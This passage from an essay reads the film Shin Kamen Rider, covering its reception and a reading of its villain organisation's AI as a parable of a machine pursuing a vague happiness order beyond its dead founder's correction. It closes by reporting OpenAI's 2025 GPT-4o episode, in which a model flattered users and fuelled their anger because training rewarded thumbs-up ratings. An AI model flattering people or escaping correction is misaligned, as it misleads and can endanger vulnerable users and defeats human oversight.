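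The Riders owe their strength to SHOCKER, and Hongo never asked for his. Dr Midorikawa remodelled him without permission and told him afterwards that Hongo had wanted it. SHOCKER could use the same justification for any of its recruits. Ichimonji is less troubled by the change. He used to expose wrongdoing through writing and photography, and he rather enjoys being able to fight it physically.

The film also keeps reminding the audience of the harm its heroes' violence does. CINEMORE notes how often blood stains Hongo's gloves and boots, and asks whether good and evil are so different if both settle matters by violence. Hongo wanted power because someone killed his father, but he becomes a killer himself by using it. Anime News Network's *Shin Kamen Rider* observes that he finds this unforgivable even as he resolves to continue. Ruriko helps kill people she grew up with. Sosuke Ikematsu,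 who plays Hongo, said in an interview quoted by CINEMORE that it was time to stop taking for granted that a hero must use violence on everyone's behalf.

Some of SHOCKER's members also have a better chance of mercy than others. Ruriko can "pariphalyze" SHOCKER's programming. TV Tropes explains this invented word as her ability to neutralise prana-based technology through her eyes. She frees Ichimonji this way but fails against Ichiro, whose prana is too strong. Nobody tries it on the foot soldiers, who may have no will left to free. Ruriko is dead by the time the 11 Grasshopper-Augs attack, and the Riders destroy them all. If these are the schoolchildren whom SHOCKER kidnapped, as TV Tropes suspects, Hongo and Ichimonji have killed some of its most helpless victims. Hongo bows his head over them, and Ichimonji, who had been joking until then, does the same.

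## How the film was received and read as a parable about AI

*Shin Kamen Rider* sold well for a Kamen Rider film but rather poorly for one of Anno's "Shin" films. Critics mostly liked it, chiefly for its unhappy hero, and few paid much attention to the AI.

### Box office, award and sequel

The film opened second in Japan, behind the romance *My Happy Marriage*. It sold 345,000 tickets and took 542 million yen (about $4.12 million) in its first three days, according to Pineda (2023), in *Shin Kamen Rider Film Becomes Highest-Earning Kamen Rider Film*. By Sunday 23 April it had earned 2.02 billion yen. Pineda reports that it was the first Kamen Rider film to pass 2 billion yen, which made it the highest-earning film in the franchise.

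That record is open to some doubt. According to published figures, a 2009 film, *Kamen Rider Decade: All Riders vs. Dai-Shocker*, earned about 2.15 billion yen. *Neofilms Reveals Shin Kamen Rider Film's Opening Dates in 4 Countries* (Pineda, 2023) reports that Anno's film had earned only 2.11 billion by mid-June. But the 2009 film played in a double bill with a film from another superhero series, so not all of the money can be attributed to Kamen Rider. This may be why the 2023 reports leave it out.

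*Shin Ultraman*, which Anno wrote, had done much better a year earlier. It took 993 million yen in its first three days and 2.03 billion by the end of its second weekend (Pineda, 2022, *Shin Ultraman Stays at #1, 1st Fullmetal Alchemist Live-Action Sequel Opens*). *Shin Kamen Rider* needed more than five weeks to earn as much as *Shin Ultraman* had in ten days. It also missed Screen Daily's list of Japan's 20 biggest films of 2023, where the last film had taken 2.60 billion yen. In early April, Mikikazu Komatsu of the anime site Crunchyroll wrote that devoted fans were much quieter about *Shin Kamen Rider* than they had been about the two previous Shin films.

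American cinemas showed the film on 31 May and 5 June 2023, and Amazon began streaming it in more than 200 countries and territories on 21 July. Tokyo's film reporters gave Minami Hamabe, who plays Ruriko, the Blue Ribbon Award for Best Supporting Actress for her work in both this film and *Godzilla Minus One*.

The sequel that Anno described in April 2023 was still only an idea in March 2025, when Siliconera's *Hideaki Anno Working on Shin Kamen Rider Sequel* reported that he was writing the script but that Toei had not approved the film. The headline may overstate the project's progress, because in the message Siliconera translates, Anno says he is writing scripts for five other works.

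### What critics liked

Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews, counts 16 of 18 critics' reviews of *Shin Kamen Rider* (89%) as positive. The critics' average score was a more modest 7 out of 10.

Many reviewers praised Hongo for hating the killing he has to do. In a weekly superhero series, the hero kills a villain and some nameless henchmen in every episode, and nobody gives it much thought. Hioe argues that Anno confronts this habit by making the villains people Ruriko knew, often as friends. When Hongo loses someone close to him, he weeps uncontrollably, which action heroes rarely do. The GamerBraves reviewer found him relatable because most people would probably react the same way if they learned they had become a walking weapon.

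CINEMORE goes further and argues that Hongo is a hero because he acts for other people and tries to save friends and enemies alike, not because he fights. The article compares the film with *My Hero Academia* and *Demon Slayer*, two popular manga and anime series whose heroes also try to understand or mourn the people they fight. On this view, Anno's film reflects the 2020s as much as it does 1971, when the original series began.

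Others thought Ruriko was the better character. The Spool's critic called the film the best of the year so far, largely because of her farewell message. Unseen Japan's *Shin Kamen Rider is a Fun Step Down for “Shin” Series* ranks it as clearly the weakest of the live-action Shin films but still finds her more of a protagonist than the Rider. Richard Eisenbeis gave the film a B+ in his Anime News Network review and thought Ruriko's partnership with the Rider made up for most of its faults.

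Hajime Kasai of IGN Japan gave the film 7 out of 10 and thought that Anno had taken his inhuman view of the world further than in *Evangelion*. This is hard to reconcile with Hioe's headline, which calls the film humanistic. The same scenes can support both readings, since people keep getting killed and Hongo cries over them.

The style divided critics too. Anno cuts abruptly between striking poses, and In Review Online's critic compared the fights to manga panels, which direct attention to the costumes and settings rather than to athletic skill. Ogiue Maniax's *Putting the “Origin” in Original*, a blog review, defends even the clumsy costumes. The production could easily have made them sleeker, so the author thinks the awkwardness is deliberate and rather human. Unseen Japan's reviewer thought the quick cuts and poor computer graphics spoiled the action, and the Bat-Aug looked embarrassing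 whenever he moved.

### Too much explanation, too fast

Even admirers complained about the pace. Eisenbeis counts five acts, each with its own villain, and thinks the story should have been a short television series. The first 15 minutes have to cover the hero's origin, SHOCKER's background and the first big fight. The Spool's critic loved the film but almost got lost in the frantic first 15 to 20 minutes. The Film Stage's critic thought the whole film felt like a compilation of episodes from a series that never aired.

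In Review Online's critic enjoyed the film but called its explanations about computers and the afterlife "nigh impenetrable". The GamerBraves reviewer also noticed a lot of exposition but found the ideas interesting enough not to mind.

These complaints matter to how viewers understand the AI, because the film introduces it largely through such speeches. A viewer who stops listening when Ruriko explains SHOCKER's history can still follow every fight, but will probably think that Ichiro runs the organisation.

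### The charge of conservatism

The Film Stage published the harshest of these reviews, objecting mainly to the film's politics. The critic finds a "cold, conservative cynicism" in the film for several reasons. Each villain wants to change society radically for the greater happiness of all, and the heroes stop every one of them on behalf of the government. The lesson of Hongo's memories of his policeman father appears to be that a real hero pulls the trigger, provided he feels bad about it. In the final battle, Hongo shouts that he is going to change himself and not the world. Ichimonji, an independent journalist, at first refuses to work for the state because it would compromise his commitment to the truth, but ends the film working with its agents.

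Ichimonji's change of mind is the best evidence for this charge. The film presents it as a touching moment and doesn't explore what he loses as a journalist. The point about the trigger is weaker, because Hongo refuses to kill the Wasp-Aug and a government agent shoots her. CINEMORE also notes that Hongo tries persuasion and sometimes runs away. The film doesn't make the state look especially trustworthy either. The GamerBraves reviewer describes its officials as shady people with their own motives.

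Anno's idea for a sequel, in which politicians and bureaucrats join SHOCKER, also counts against the charge. If he had that in mind while he wrote the first film, Ichimonji's alliance with the government was a mistake that the sequel would have revealed. But audiences can judge only the first film, where the alliance looks like a happy ending.

### Whether SHOCKER has an ideology

Hioe liked the film but thought that SHOCKER's lack of a coherent ideology was a weak point.

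One can reply that the members are supposed to disagree, because SHOCKER lets each of them define happiness. Even The Film Stage's critic, who disliked the film, noticed that every villain had a different idea of happiness.

This answers only part of Hioe's complaint, because the Augments' goals are incompatible as well as different. The Wasp-Aug wants to enslave the world, and Ichiro wants to remove everyone's soul, which would leave her nobody to enslave. An organisation that meant to make all of humanity happy would have to choose between them, and SHOCKER never does. Hioe treats this as a fault in the script, but it makes more sense as a fault in SHOCKER, because an AI that counts each recruit's happiness separately has no reason to notice the conflict.

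Still, a film can explain a good idea badly. If a careful critic can't say what the villains have in common after watching it, Anno probably needed another scene or two about the AI.

### A cult, a company or a faulty machine

Reviewers who considered SHOCKER's purpose mostly compared it to a cult. Hioe compares it to a religious cult, while The Spool's critic calls it a tech cult whose billionaire founder had lost touch with humanity, and thinks its members are running away from every feeling except an empty euphoria. Umar Ali, in The Upcoming's *Shin Masked Rider*, finds that SHOCKER has a similar feel to Happy Science, a Japanese religious movement that Ryuho Okawa founded in 1986.

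Ali doesn't develop the comparison, but the similarities are easy to see. Both organisations put happiness in their names and promise it to their followers. SHOCKER also looks for recruits who have suffered, punishes deserters and brainwashes people it doesn't trust. The comparison fits the beliefs of SHOCKER's members less well. Cults generally have a teacher whose doctrine followers must accept, whereas SHOCKER's founder is dead and the Augments make up their own doctrines.

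The GamerBraves reviewer instead sees SHOCKER as a large corporation that is inhuman because it relies too much on AI and modern technology. This reading puts the blame on people. The founder had the money to help others directly, but he asked a machine to work out how and then left it in charge. The reading is less convincing as a criticism of business, because SHOCKER doesn't appear to sell anything or seek profit. The reviewer also points out that the film doesn't reject technology. Hongo can fight SHOCKER only with the body that SHOCKER's technology gave him.

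In Review Online's critic blames the machine, calling it "an AI gone astray", partly because the review treats Ichiro's plan as the AI's own. But "astray" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the AI abandoned its task, as rebellious computers often do in films. SHOCKER's AI never rebels, and it is still working on the founder's order when the film ends.

### How much exists on the film and AI

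Web searches in English and Japanese found no essay, paper or post by an AI researcher that treats the film as a parable about AI. The searches could easily have missed a passing mention in a technical paper, but there is no substantial body of commentary.

Film critics have written little about the AI. Hioe, the GamerBraves reviewer and In Review Online's critic each mention it in a sentence or so. The reviews in The Film Stage, The Upcoming, The Spool, Anime News Network, Unseen Japan and Ogiue Maniax don't mention it. Anime News Network's synopsis and Unseen Japan's review describe SHOCKER's goal as world domination, which was the aim of the 1971 organisation. Nine reviews are a small sample, but they suggest that many viewers didn't notice that an AI was behind the villains.

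### Whether the parable holds

The story has the elements of a parable about AI. The founder gives a kind instruction that few people would object to, and the machine carries it out without checking whether he would have approved of the results. He is dead, so he can't correct it, and SHOCKER kills members who try. The filmmakers also seem to have taken the AI seriously, since the official prequel manga went to a writer known for stories about AI.

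The obvious objection to reading the film as a parable about AI is that the AI hardly does anything on screen. Its robot, K, makes polite conversation, while people commit the murders, several of them driven by grief or resentment. Ichiro wants to empty the world because a stranger killed his mother, and he might have wanted the same thing even in a world without computers. In Review Online's critic describes a sad film about feeling alienated from a world that other people made, and that description would still fit if the film had no AI in it.

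One way to test the objection is to take Ichiro out of the story. The Wasp-Aug would still have enslaved a town, and the Bat-Aug would still be working on his virus. SHOCKER would still look for desperate people and give them power without checking what they meant to do with it, so it would probably find another Ichiro eventually. His grief explains why this particular disaster nearly happened, but the AI's policy put him in a position to cause it.

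The reason the planner has to be a machine is less clear. A board of loyal trustees with the founder's fortune, the same order and the same surgeons could have adopted the same policy and done much the same damage. The AI makes some of this more believable, because human trustees might lose their nerve after the first few murders, quarrel, or retire, whereas the AI has followed the same policy throughout. But the film never shows the AI considering a doubt and dismissing it, so viewers have to infer this difference themselves.

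The AI narrowed its order, which in the Kamen Rider Wiki's version covers all of mankind, so its mistake wasn't following instructions too exactly either.

The Film Stage's complaint also complicates the AI reading. If every villain who wants to make people happier turns out to be dangerous, the film may distrust anyone who tries to improve the world, and the AI is only one example. Ruriko's warning about ideas that let some people manage everyone else would apply equally to a government or a church. The film works as a parable about AI, but AI doesn't seem to have been Anno's main concern.

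### A real case: the flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI had a milder version of SHOCKER's problem in 2025, when an update to ChatGPT pleased users in ways that weren't good for them. The company gave its account in two posts that spring, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for users with poor mental health. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

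The cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to give highly rated answers. OpenAI combined several scores, and for this update it added one that drew on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that its combined changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

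Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and a flattering one gets 6. Training on that score alone favours honesty. Now suppose the honest answer gets 4 points from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the flattering one gets 9. If the two scores count equally, the honest answer averages 6 and the flattering one 7.5, so training favours flattery, although nobody at the company chose that.

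SHOCKER makes a similar mistake when it lets the Augments judge their own happiness. The Spider-Aug regards killing as the happiness that SHOCKER gave him, so he would presumably have pressed the thumbs-up button. In both cases a person's satisfaction is the measure of what is good for them, and it is a particularly poor measure when they are angry or desperate.

The likeness doesn't go much further. Nobody had ordered GPT-4o to make humanity happy, and it had no plan for doing so. It also didn't seek out people in despair or alter their bodies. Its behavior came from a badly balanced score used in training, whereas SHOCKER's AI worked out a policy from an instruction.

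The biggest difference is that OpenAI's staff were still there to change their minds, and they went back to an earlier version of the model within days. But they had missed a warning sign before the release, when some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the users who had tried the new version seemed to like it.
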